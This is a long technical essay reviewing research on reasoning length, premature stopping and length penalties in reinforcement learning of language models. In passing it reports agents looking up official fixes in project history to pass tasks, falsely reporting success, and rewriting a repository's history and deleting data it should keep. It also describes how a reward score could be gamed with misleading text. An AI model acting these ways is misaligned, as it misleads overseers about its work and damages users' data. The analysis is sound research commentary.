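More reasoning effort usually improves average scores. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's own results for V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, using roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. At the lower setting, however, the model had been told to reason less, so it was partly following instructions when it stopped.

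The average can hide losses on individual tasks, but those losses may be due to chance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings on eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such losses were about as frequent as expected by chance. The eight losses are therefore poor evidence that extra reasoning harmed the model on those tasks.

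Higher effort can also make a model more likely to look up the answer. On a set of software tasks where the project's history contained the official fix, GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the second-highest level. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of thinking longer therefore came from finding the official fix.

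Counting reasoning tokens can also mislead because models can reason in the visible reply instead. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models can work out which of several conflicting instructions takes priority. GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5% with reasoning off to 60.9% at high effort, but two Claude models did worse at low effort than with thinking off. With thinking off, the Claude models had worked through each conflict in the visible reply, and at low effort they stopped doing so. If only the separate reasoning tokens were counted, these models would seem to have done better without reasoning.

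Comparisons between models are even less informative. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles, and those that used more thinking tokens succeeded less often (correlation −0.75). The weaker models thought for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones, while the stronger models did most of their thinking on the hard tasks.

Adaptive thinking is meant to match a model's effort to the task, but models may struggle to judge in advance how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose an effort level from a task's description. Starting at the lowest level and raising it only after an outside check rejected the result worked better, and solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level.

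### When an agent declares the job done

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, also has to decide when the task is complete. It can stop after too few actions, or report success without noticing that it has failed. The second mistake is more like a doctor discharging a patient with the wrong diagnosis.

Sun and colleagues describe a DNA insertion task that GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort but failed at its highest effort. At the highest effort, the model reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the task's automatic checker found that it did not. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a code repository. At maximum effort it did more checking than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted something it was supposed to keep.

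More checking might not have caught these errors, because a model can only check the requirements it has understood. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, it made an average of 6.6 checks per task at low effort and 12.3 at high effort. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

Two runs can show that current models sometimes falsely report success, but not how often. To estimate the rate, researchers could take every run in which the agent declared itself finished and count how many the checker rejected. They could then tell the agent to continue, without telling it what was wrong, and see how many failures it repaired. The repaired failures would be the clearest cases of stopping too soon.

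### What response length can reveal

Researchers can best judge from response length whether a model stops too early by deliberately changing that length while keeping the model and the questions the same. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, raising the effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models from medium to high improved their results overall, even though they wrote more on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions probably cause both long responses and errors, so the longer wrong answers don't necessarily mean that more reasoning caused the mistakes.

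Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't establish that longer thinking causes errors. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that o3-mini became more accurate when they raised its effort setting. But when they let it choose its own length, its longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. An early mistake may itself make an attempt longer, as the model attempts to correct the mistake.

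Response length is almost no help in detecting early commitment. In the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong solution early and then used up its remaining tokens without recovering, so these responses were long despite the early commitment. In the 41 puzzle, a model that was 95% confident from the start still wrote out a search.

Even a large drop in length after training is ambiguous. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then compared it with the original model when both could use 64,000:

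| Benchmark | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, trained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 27,320 | 6,220 | −24.6 points |
| GPQA (science) | 11,150 | 4,560 | −2.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 38,320 | 8,310 | −1.0 point |

After training, responses were about 77% shorter on AIME and 78% shorter on LiveCodeBench. On AIME, the trained model missed many answers that longer reasoning could have reached. On LiveCodeBench, it solved almost as many problems as the original model, but the comparison somewhat favors the trained model because the original ran out of tokens on 45% of those problems and might have solved more with a higher limit.

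## When does a reward for correct answers favour stopping early?

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favour stopping early, as long as more reasoning improves the answer and token use is neither limited nor penalised. In practice, developers usually cap the length of responses and often deduct reward for long ones. The training algorithm can also make responses longer or shorter even when the reward does not depend on length.

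### Reasoning as a stopping problem

Suppose a model's chance of being right on some type of question rises with the length of its reasoning, but each additional thousand tokens helps less than the last. One developer uses a plain outcome reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another uses the same reward but deducts 0.06 per thousand tokens when the answer is correct.

| Tokens | Chance of being right, and expected outcome reward | Reward for a correct answer, with penalty | Expected reward, with penalty |
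|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.470 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.616 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.656 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.646 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.609 |

The outcome reward favours using 5,000 tokens, because the chance of being right is still rising. A model that learned to maximise the penalised reward would stop at 3,000 tokens and be wrong 20% of the time, when another 2,000 tokens would have reduced that to 13%.

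The best stopping point depends on the size of the penalty. In this example, it is still 5,000 tokens if the penalty is below about 0.02 per thousand tokens, 3,000 if the penalty is between 0.05 and 0.10, and 1,000 if the penalty is above about 0.22.

Stopping at 3,000 tokens is sensible if mistakes do little harm, for instance when the user wants a quick suggestion and can check it, but premature if they do a lot. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.06 whether or not the answer is right. The expected value is then 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02 after 3,000 tokens and 0.87 − 3 × 0.13 − 0.30 = 0.18 after 5,000, so the longer reasoning is better. A developer has to choose the penalty for wrong answers during training, before knowing which kind of question the model will face.

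A plain outcome reward also favours the longer reasoning, but it doesn't directly reward the model for staying open to other answers. GRPO credits every token of a correct rollout equally, so a model that settles on its answer in the first sentence and then writes another 5,000 tokens loses reward only if this habit makes it wrong more often.

### How GRPO treats short and long responses

Standard GRPO also influences response length, because it divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

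Suppose two correct rollouts for the 41 puzzle each have an advantage of +1. One contains a 400-token search, and the other has its answer from the start and is only 100 tokens long. Each token of the shorter rollout gets a push of 1/100 = 0.01, and each token of the longer one gets 1/400 = 0.0025. For two wrong rollouts of the same lengths, the pushes are −0.01 and −0.0025, so the longer one is penalised less per token.

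Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a version that omits both this division and the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. In this experiment, the bias therefore mainly prolonged failed attempts, which is closer to overthinking than to premature closure.

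Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the reasoning behind this. Dividing by length gives each token in a longer response less weight, but the response also has more tokens. In the example, 400 tokens at 0.0025 each and 100 tokens at 0.01 each both give a total weight of 1.

They reach a similar conclusion by analysing the token that ends the response. An update with a negative advantage makes the model less likely to end the response at that point, and one with a positive advantage makes it more likely. Their proof holds earlier tokens fixed, so it covers only the decision to end there. They also show that when two correct responses differ in length, the shorter one usually gets the stronger push at its first token. That result depends on the division by length that Liu and colleagues removed, so the two papers disagree less than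 the dispute suggests.

### The sign of the reward

Fatemi and colleagues make a stronger case for another algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to estimate how well a response is going. They show that the average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

Here T is the length of the response, λ is a setting that is usually 0.95, and R has the same sign as the reward. With R = −0.5, the formula gives 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 4,000, so training favours the longer incorrect response. When R is positive, both values become negative and training favours the shorter correct response.

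To test this, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems it had never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it could not solve, the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

The difference arises because the rewards give GRPO no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, which leaves only the penalty for drifting from the original model. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that short responses incur less of this penalty. Such a collapse is unlikely in ordinary training, because most batches include some problems that the model solves some of the time, and some developers omit the drift penalty. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to give up almost immediately without any reward for brevity.

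Other experiments support the link between failure and length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on Countdown using either correct rollouts alone or wrong ones alone. Only training on the wrong rollouts reproduced the early growth in response length seen in ordinary training with division by the standard deviation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer responses than one trained on correct responses alone.

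*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) instead offers the explanation that longer responses have more influence on the update because they contribute more tokens to it. That fits poorly with standard GRPO, which divides by response length and so gives every response equal total weight.

If the sign of the reward matters this much, training on problems that the model sometimes solves should shorten its responses even without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues tested this with PPO on eight mathematics problems. Across four benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 54% shorter on average, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%.

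The whole rise came from a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy went from 40.6% to 53.1%. On the three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The losses are small for such a large reduction in length, but we would expect them if some of the shorter responses had stopped too soon.

### How a tiny length penalty becomes a large one

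Separately, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies both rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones, as Liu and colleagues note. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the formula as producing its largest advantages on prompts where almost all rollouts have the same outcome. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure in an evenly split group.

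*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies an opposing error on hard questions. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time and produces four rollouts. A correct rollout earns a reward of 1, which is 0.90 above the model's true average. But under GRPO, the model learns only from groups with both successes and failures. The average reward in such a group is at least 0.25, so a correct rollout is at most 0.75 above it, and rare successes on hard questions get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

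The division matters most when every rollout is correct and the reward includes a length penalty. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, show that the size of the penalty then almost cancels out. If β is the penalty per token and L_i the penalised length of rollout i, the advantage is

A_i = −β(L_i − mean) / (β × std + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Unless β is so small that ε matters, it disappears from the result.

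For example, with a penalty of 0.06 per thousand tokens, four correct rollouts of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens get rewards of 0.88, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. With a penalty of 0.0001 per thousand tokens, they get 0.9998, 0.9997, 0.9996 and 0.9995. In both cases the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. However small the penalty, the longest correct rollout therefore gets a more negative advantage than a wrong answer gets in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

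This pressure is strongest on questions that the model reliably answers correctly, where shorter reasoning is usually safest. The danger is that the model learns to reason briefly on easy questions and then does the same on hard ones. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. Dr. GRPO would also avoid it, because it omits the division and so does not magnify a tiny penalty.

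### Token limits, discounts and penalties

Different ways of penalising length can lead to opposite decisions on a question that needs long reasoning. Suppose the model has no chance of answering correctly until it has reasoned for a certain number of tokens, and a 50% chance after that. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 0, or close to it.

| Reward scheme | Expected reward if 10,000 tokens are needed | Expected reward if 20,000 tokens are needed |
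|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward with a limit of 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Each token reduces the value of a correct answer by 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.06 per thousand tokens, deducted only from correct answers | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.06 per thousand tokens, deducted from every response | −0.10 | −0.70 |

A token limit leaves the reward unchanged up to the limit and removes it completely after that, so further reasoning is pointless. The third scheme, discounting, always rewards a correct answer more than a wrong one, but gives little reward for a correct answer that takes long reasoning to reach. Fatemi and colleagues warn that if a problem needs more reasoning than the discount effectively allows for, the model may fail to learn that reaching the answer is worthwhile. In the earlier example with five possible lengths, this discount also favours stopping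 at 3,000 tokens.

Fatemi and colleagues consider a penalty on every token more dangerous, because the model may end its response just to limit the penalty. In the last row of the table, giving up immediately is the best policy even when the model has a 50% chance of success.

A deduction that applies only to correct answers is safer at first, but it can eventually make a long correct answer score below a wrong one. At 0.06 per thousand tokens, the reward for a correct answer falls below zero after about 16,700 tokens. If one rollout in a group of four solves the problem in 17,000 tokens and the others fail, the rewards are −0.02, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the only correct rollout an advantage of −1.73. Developers can prevent this by choosing a smaller penalty or stopping the deduction before the reward reaches zero.

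### What length penalties do to accuracy

Several groups have trained models with length penalties or strict limits and then tested them on problems of different difficulty. In the table, GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, MATH500 is harder, and AIME is the hardest. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-1.5B that has already had further reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Easier set: accuracy | Easier set: tokens | AIME: accuracy | AIME: tokens |
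|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, strict limit (Hou) | 95.1% → 93.8% (MATH500) | 4,289 → 2,162 | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, strict limit (Hou) | 82.9% → 83.2% (MATH500) | 5,560 → 1,938 | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, length penalty (Yu) | 78.5% → 84.3% (GSM8K) | 1,009 → 530 | 30.0% → 25.8% | 12,256 → 5,386 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, length penalty (Peng) | 81.2% → 76.1% (GSM8K) | 1,683 → 421 | 21.9% → 23.3% | 12,158 → 10,160 |
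| DeepScaleR, length penalty (Peng) | 86.9% → 77.2% (GSM8K) | 1,700 → 224 | 31.1% → 27.5% | 8,301 → 6,437 |

The first two rows come from *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave no reward to any response that had not answered within a token limit, and lowered that limit in stages from 4,000 to 2,000. QwQ-32B lost about one point on MATH500 and six on the AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its average accuracy over four benchmarks (57.4% compared with 56.8%) while using about a third as many tokens. Both models still wrote far more than 2,000 tokens on AIME problems, so the training had not taught them to stop at a fixed length.

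The third row shows a comparison method that Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*. The penalty made the model better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, as we would expect if it had removed useless text on the easy problems and useful reasoning on the hard ones.

The last two rows, from *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), complicate this picture. The penalty did the most damage on the easiest problems, where DeepScaleR's responses shrank by 87% and its accuracy fell by almost ten points. The effect that Chang and colleagues describe may partly explain this, since groups in which every rollout is correct are most common on easy questions. Even a simple problem can need a few lines of working, for which 224 tokens may not always be enough.

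Comparing a trained model with the original can hide the accuracy lost to a penalty. R1-Distill-1.5B had learned by imitating R1's responses and had not had reinforcement learning, so almost any such training would improve it. Peng and colleagues also trained it without a penalty, which raised its accuracy to 85.1% on GSM8K and 25.0% on the AIME. With the penalty, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than this on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on the AIME, although the two runs used slightly different algorithms. Hou and colleagues may have seen clearer losses in QwQ-32B and DeepScaleR because those models had already had reinforcement learning.

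The token limit used in testing also affects measured accuracy. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text after the final answer first appears, and only in correct responses. Their method cut the length of R1-Distill-1.5B's responses by 53% and raised its AIME accuracy from 19.2% to 29.0%. But they tested with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the original model had not finished reasoning in 351 of its 480 AIME attempts. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Hou and colleagues measured the original model's accuracy at 29.4%. The trained model seems to reach its answers in fewer tokens but to be no better at the mathematics.

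Unlike a penalty on the whole response, a penalty on only the text after the answer appears doesn't apply to the search for an answer, but it still discourages checking. A model that learns to skip checks that would have confirmed right answers may also skip checks that would have caught wrong ones, because it can't distinguish the two cases before checking.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

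A length penalty could instead be weaker on harder questions. Peng and colleagues multiply theirs by the share of rollouts in the group that are correct, and compare each correct response's length only with the lengths of other correct responses. If one rollout in eight is correct, the penalty has an eighth of its full strength. With this penalty, DeepScaleR's responses on GSM8K shortened from 1,700 tokens to 672 with no change in accuracy. On AIME, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 under the plain penalty, and R1-Distill-1.5B reached 26.5%, slightly above the version trained without a penalty.

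Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, provide a cleaner test on a 15-billion-parameter model. They trained two versions with the same data and algorithm, changing only the penalty for responses that neared the 16,000-token limit. One version always used the full penalty. The other multiplied the penalty on correct responses by the share of correct rollouts.

| Benchmark | Original model | Full penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
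|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |

The two trained versions wrote almost equally long responses on the AIME, but their accuracy differed by 6.6 points because they distributed their tokens differently across problems. On the hardest problems, the difficulty-aware version wrote more and solved 22%, compared with 10% for the full-penalty version. On the easiest, it slightly shortened its correct responses. Pardinas and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the full-penalty version solved them, so some of the improvement on the hardest problems may reflect that version's bad luck on them. With 20 attempts per problem, luck is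 unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Choosing easier training questions can also help. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a reward for correct answers given within 4,000 tokens. When they used only questions that the model solved at most half the time, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell on several benchmarks. A model trained only on easier questions did about as well on the 2025 AIME as one trained on the full set.

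Wu and colleagues' more convincing explanation for the collapse is a shortage of rewarded responses. On a hard question, a long correct response earns 0, as a wrong one does, so the few rewarded responses are all short, and some may be correct by luck. They also attribute the collapse partly to a length penalty on wrong responses, but under their reward a wrong response earns 0 at any length.

A further experiment shows how a model can learn that brevity itself earns the reward. Wu and colleagues removed every wrong response from training, so the training encouraged short correct responses and discouraged long correct ones. Without short wrong responses, the model had no evidence that a quick answer could fail, and it eventually stopped reasoning almost entirely.

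Penalties can also fragment reasoning without shortening it. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 500 difficult problems from Omni-MATH. The model solved 42.4% using an average of 7,994 tokens when trained with a length penalty called LCPO, compared with 44.2% using 5,131 tokens when trained without a penalty. The LCPO-trained model also split its reasoning into many more pieces, most of them very short, which resembles underthinking.

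Song and colleagues' method penalises the number of pieces, and short pieces most heavily. It solved 45.6% of problems using 4,866 tokens. But when they repeated the comparison with GRPO, their method scored 1.6 points below training without a penalty, so its advantage in accuracy may be due to chance.

### Guessing when unsure

Stopping early and guessing are separate problems. A model can reason for 20,000 tokens and still guess, or stop after 100 and abstain. A length penalty affects how long the model reasons. The reward for a wrong answer, compared with the reward for no answer, determines whether it then answers or abstains.

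Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" always earns 0, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might give some.

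The same arithmetic applies to an outcome reward in training. For the 41 puzzle, the answers "I don't know" and "42" both get a reward of 0. If any other rollout in the group is correct, GRPO discourages both equally.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k. A model with probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) from answering. This is above zero when

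p > k / (1 + k)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, a developer sets k / (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

In the stopping example, the model was 80% likely to be right after 3,000 tokens and 87% after 5,000. Leaving out the cost of tokens, its expected scores for answering are:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer after 3,000 tokens | Answer after 5,000 tokens |
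|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1.00 | −0.30 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in each question so a model can adjust how cautious it is.

A penalty for wrong answers also changes the value of further reasoning. The last 2,000 tokens add 0.07 to the expected score under ordinary scoring and 0.28 at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.90, the model should abstain after either length of reasoning, because even its best answer is too uncertain.

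How strongly right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing in training depends on how often a guess succeeds. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never in Countdown. Even rare correct guesses can reinforce guessing, though. If a model guesses a person's birthday at random, about one in 46 groups of eight rollouts will contain a correct date. In a group with one correct guess, that guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and any "I don't know" gets −0.38. In the other 45 groups, every rollout earns 0, so every advantage is 0 and guessing is not discouraged.

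*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration, and adds a score for accurate confidence to the reward. Penalising wrong answers is simpler, but it can make a model too cautious. Suppose the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones then earns the most reward by abstaining every time. Once all its rollouts for a question abstain, they receive equal rewards, and GRPO can no longer improve its answers to that question.

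## Does training on outcomes make models commit earlier?

Outcome training seems to make models commit earlier on some tasks and later on others. Which of these happens appears to depend on whether written reasoning helps with the task and on how often the model already reasons well when training begins. Gai and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on outcomes amplifies premature confidence. Their training experiments support parts of that claim but don't include a comparable measurement of the same model before and after training.

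### When the reasoning disappears

Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on Countdown with GRPO and an outcome reward. Some checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) had stopped reasoning and wrote little more than an equation. When one had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, it wrote 261+278−229+194, which equals 504, and submitted that.

The researchers then asked such a checkpoint to verbalise its thinking, and compared it on 100 puzzles with a model that had kept reasoning in full. The checkpoint solved 59% of the puzzles, and the full-reasoning model solved 98%. A monitor based on o3-mini found 169 flaws in the checkpoint's reasoning and 2 in the other model's. In one case, where the task was to make 4 from four ones, the checkpoint's written reasoning reached 1+1+1+1, but its answer was (1+0)+(1+1).

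It is hard to tell from this how much the missing reasoning lowered accuracy, because Gai and colleagues don't give the first model's accuracy when it answers in its usual way. If it normally solves about 59% of the puzzles, losing its reasoning probably made it worse, but if it normally solves nearly all of them, the drop came from the unfamiliar request.

They also report that 55% of the first model's chains were prematurely confident, compared with 24% of the second's. On Countdown, however, they measure confidence in the correct answer rather than in the model's own. If a chain never gets near a solution, its measured confidence stays flat at 0%, so it can count as premature. The first model got 41 puzzles wrong. If all 41 of those chains counted as premature, the other 14 premature chains were among its 59 correct ones. That is 24%, about the same share as in the second model, which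 reasoned in full.

A second comparison, of 100 longer chains from one checkpoint, has a similar weakness. Flaws appeared in 37.3% of the prematurely confident chains and 11.8% of the others. But a wrong answer tends to make a chain count as premature, and the monitor automatically records a wrong final expression as a flaw, so the two measures would be somewhat correlated anyway. Among chains with correct answers, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%, and the 6.2% seems to come from one flawed chain out of 16.

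### Why better reasoning might not win out

Gai and colleagues propose two forces to explain why outcome training might not favour careful reasoning, even if such reasoning solves more problems. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it is high from the start. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to produce this gradual kind of reasoning early in training. On hard problems, they argue, utility can be high but accessibility low, so there is little good reasoning for training to reinforce.

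As a hypothetical example, suppose a model searches properly in 20 of 1,000 rollouts and guesses in the other 980. If searches succeed 40% of the time and guesses 10% of the time, training reinforces 8 successful searches and 98 successful guesses.

That isn't enough to make guessing win, because training also discourages 882 failed guesses and only 12 failed searches. In a simplified model with just these two kinds of response, the average push towards searching is proportional to

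p × (1 − p) × (success rate of searches − success rate of guesses)

where p is the share of rollouts that search. The push is positive whenever searches succeed more often, but at p = 0.02 it is about 13 times weaker than at p = 0.5. Rarity alone therefore slows the move towards better reasoning without reversing it. A reversal needs something more. Training might improve the guesses until searching no longer pays, for example, or the few searches in the training batches might all fail.

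Gai and colleagues tested the effects of utility and accessibility on four Countdown tasks. To estimate utility, they trained one model with a bonus for gradual confidence and another with a bonus for early confidence, then compared their accuracy. To estimate accessibility, they used the premature confidence score of an early checkpoint. Two of the tasks had similar utility, and the one with higher accessibility ended with less premature confidence. The other two had similar accessibility, and the one with higher utility ended with less premature confidence.

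Two comparisons are weak evidence for a general theory, and the estimates of utility and accessibility both have problems. The bonus for early confidence is largest when forced answers are correct in the first half of the chain and wrong in the second, so it partly rewards the model for ending up wrong, which could inflate the utility estimate. Accessibility may partly measure early success, since an early checkpoint that fails most puzzles will show few trajectories that rise towards the correct answer.

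There is stronger evidence for the broader idea that outcome training works mainly with behaviour the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model's success rate was 23.5% per attempt, and it solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts. Short training mostly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, although the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

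Outcome rewards may also discourage useful exploration when the rest of an attempt goes badly. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must gather information over several turns. An agent may ask good questions at first and then start repeating itself, and the failed ending lowers the credit for the good questions too. In a game about guessing a hidden number, the researchers cut off training attempts once a guess contradicted earlier feedback. Success after GRPO training rose from 61.3% to 91.4%, though the gains with two other algorithms were under four points.

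### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues also changed the reward, using a method they call progressive confidence shaping. It builds their weighted score for confidence trajectories, with the weights [0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5], into training. At six cuts in each rollout's chain of thought, they measure how often a forced answer is correct. On Countdown they sample ten answers at each cut, which means 60 extra short answers per rollout. They then subtract a multiple of the score from the rollout's advantage:

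new advantage = advantage − η × score

The setting η controls the strength of the shaping. Suppose the shares are 0%, 10%, 20%, 60%, 90% and 100%. The score is 0 + 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.78. With η = 0.1, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.078, so the model learns slightly more from this rollout. Other trajectories show what else the score rewards:

| Trajectory | Share of correct forced answers at the six cuts | Score |
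|---|---|---|
| Builds gradually to the right answer | 0, 10, 20, 60, 90, 100% | −0.78 |
| Right throughout | 100% at every cut | 0 |
| Wrong throughout | 0% at every cut | 0 |
| Gets close, then ends wrong | 0, 0, 20, 60, 60, 0% | −0.22 |
| Right at the start, then text that throws off the forced answers for a while | 100, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100% | −0.40 |

A chain that is right throughout is not penalized, but it does not get the bonus that a gradual chain gets. The fourth chain gets a bonus for partial progress even though its answer is wrong. The last chain gets a bonus even though the model could answer correctly before writing anything. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing text that temporarily hides an answer it already has, and its trajectory would look like real reasoning.

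Shaping had its largest effect on hard Countdown, which uses four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. Accuracy there was 61.1% with shaping and 19.1% with plain GRPO. On the easier version, accuracy was 81.4% with shaping and 79.2% with plain GRPO.

Gai and colleagues also applied the shaping only to rollouts with correct answers, to separate the bonus for gradual confidence from the credit for partial progress. This still beat plain GRPO by 24.0 points on the hard version, so partial credit for wrong answers can't explain the whole improvement, although it may account for the other 18 points.

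The size of the gain is surprising because η was only 0.01 on the hard version. The score stays between −0.9 and 0.9, so shaping could change an advantage by at most 0.009, whereas a lone correct rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero but shaping still gives the model something to learn from, which may be why such a small term matters.

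Another possibility is that the plain run went unusually badly. With 128 attempts at each puzzle, the plain model solved only 24.0% of them, compared with 81.2% for the shaped model. The plain model therefore solved about a quarter of the puzzles fairly reliably and never solved the rest. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, and its appendix gives the plain model's accuracy as about 30%, not 19.1%. Several runs of each kind would show how much of the 42-point gap is due to shaping.

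The gains in science and mathematics were smaller:

| Model and test | Measure | Plain GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | Accuracy | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | Accuracy | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | Accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard mathematics | Accuracy | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Solved within 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |
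| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HMMT 2025 | Solved within 64 attempts | 10.0% | 16.7% |

The last two tests have 30 problems each, so each gain amounts to two more problems solved. Gai and colleagues also chose which checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to test by its score on HMMT, a student mathematics competition, so its HMMT result is less independent. The science results are more consistent, but the gains don't rise steadily with model size, since the middle-sized model gained least.

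On hard Countdown, shaping also reduced the share of reasoning chains with at least one flaw from 93.5% to 45.5%, but most of that drop follows from the rise in accuracy, because every wrong expression counts as a flaw. Among correct answers alone, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2%, which is better evidence that the reasoning improved. On AIME mathematics problems with misleading hints added, the shaped model mentioned the hint in 22.2% of its chains, compared with 15.2% for the plain model.

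### Does the score measure commitment or failure?

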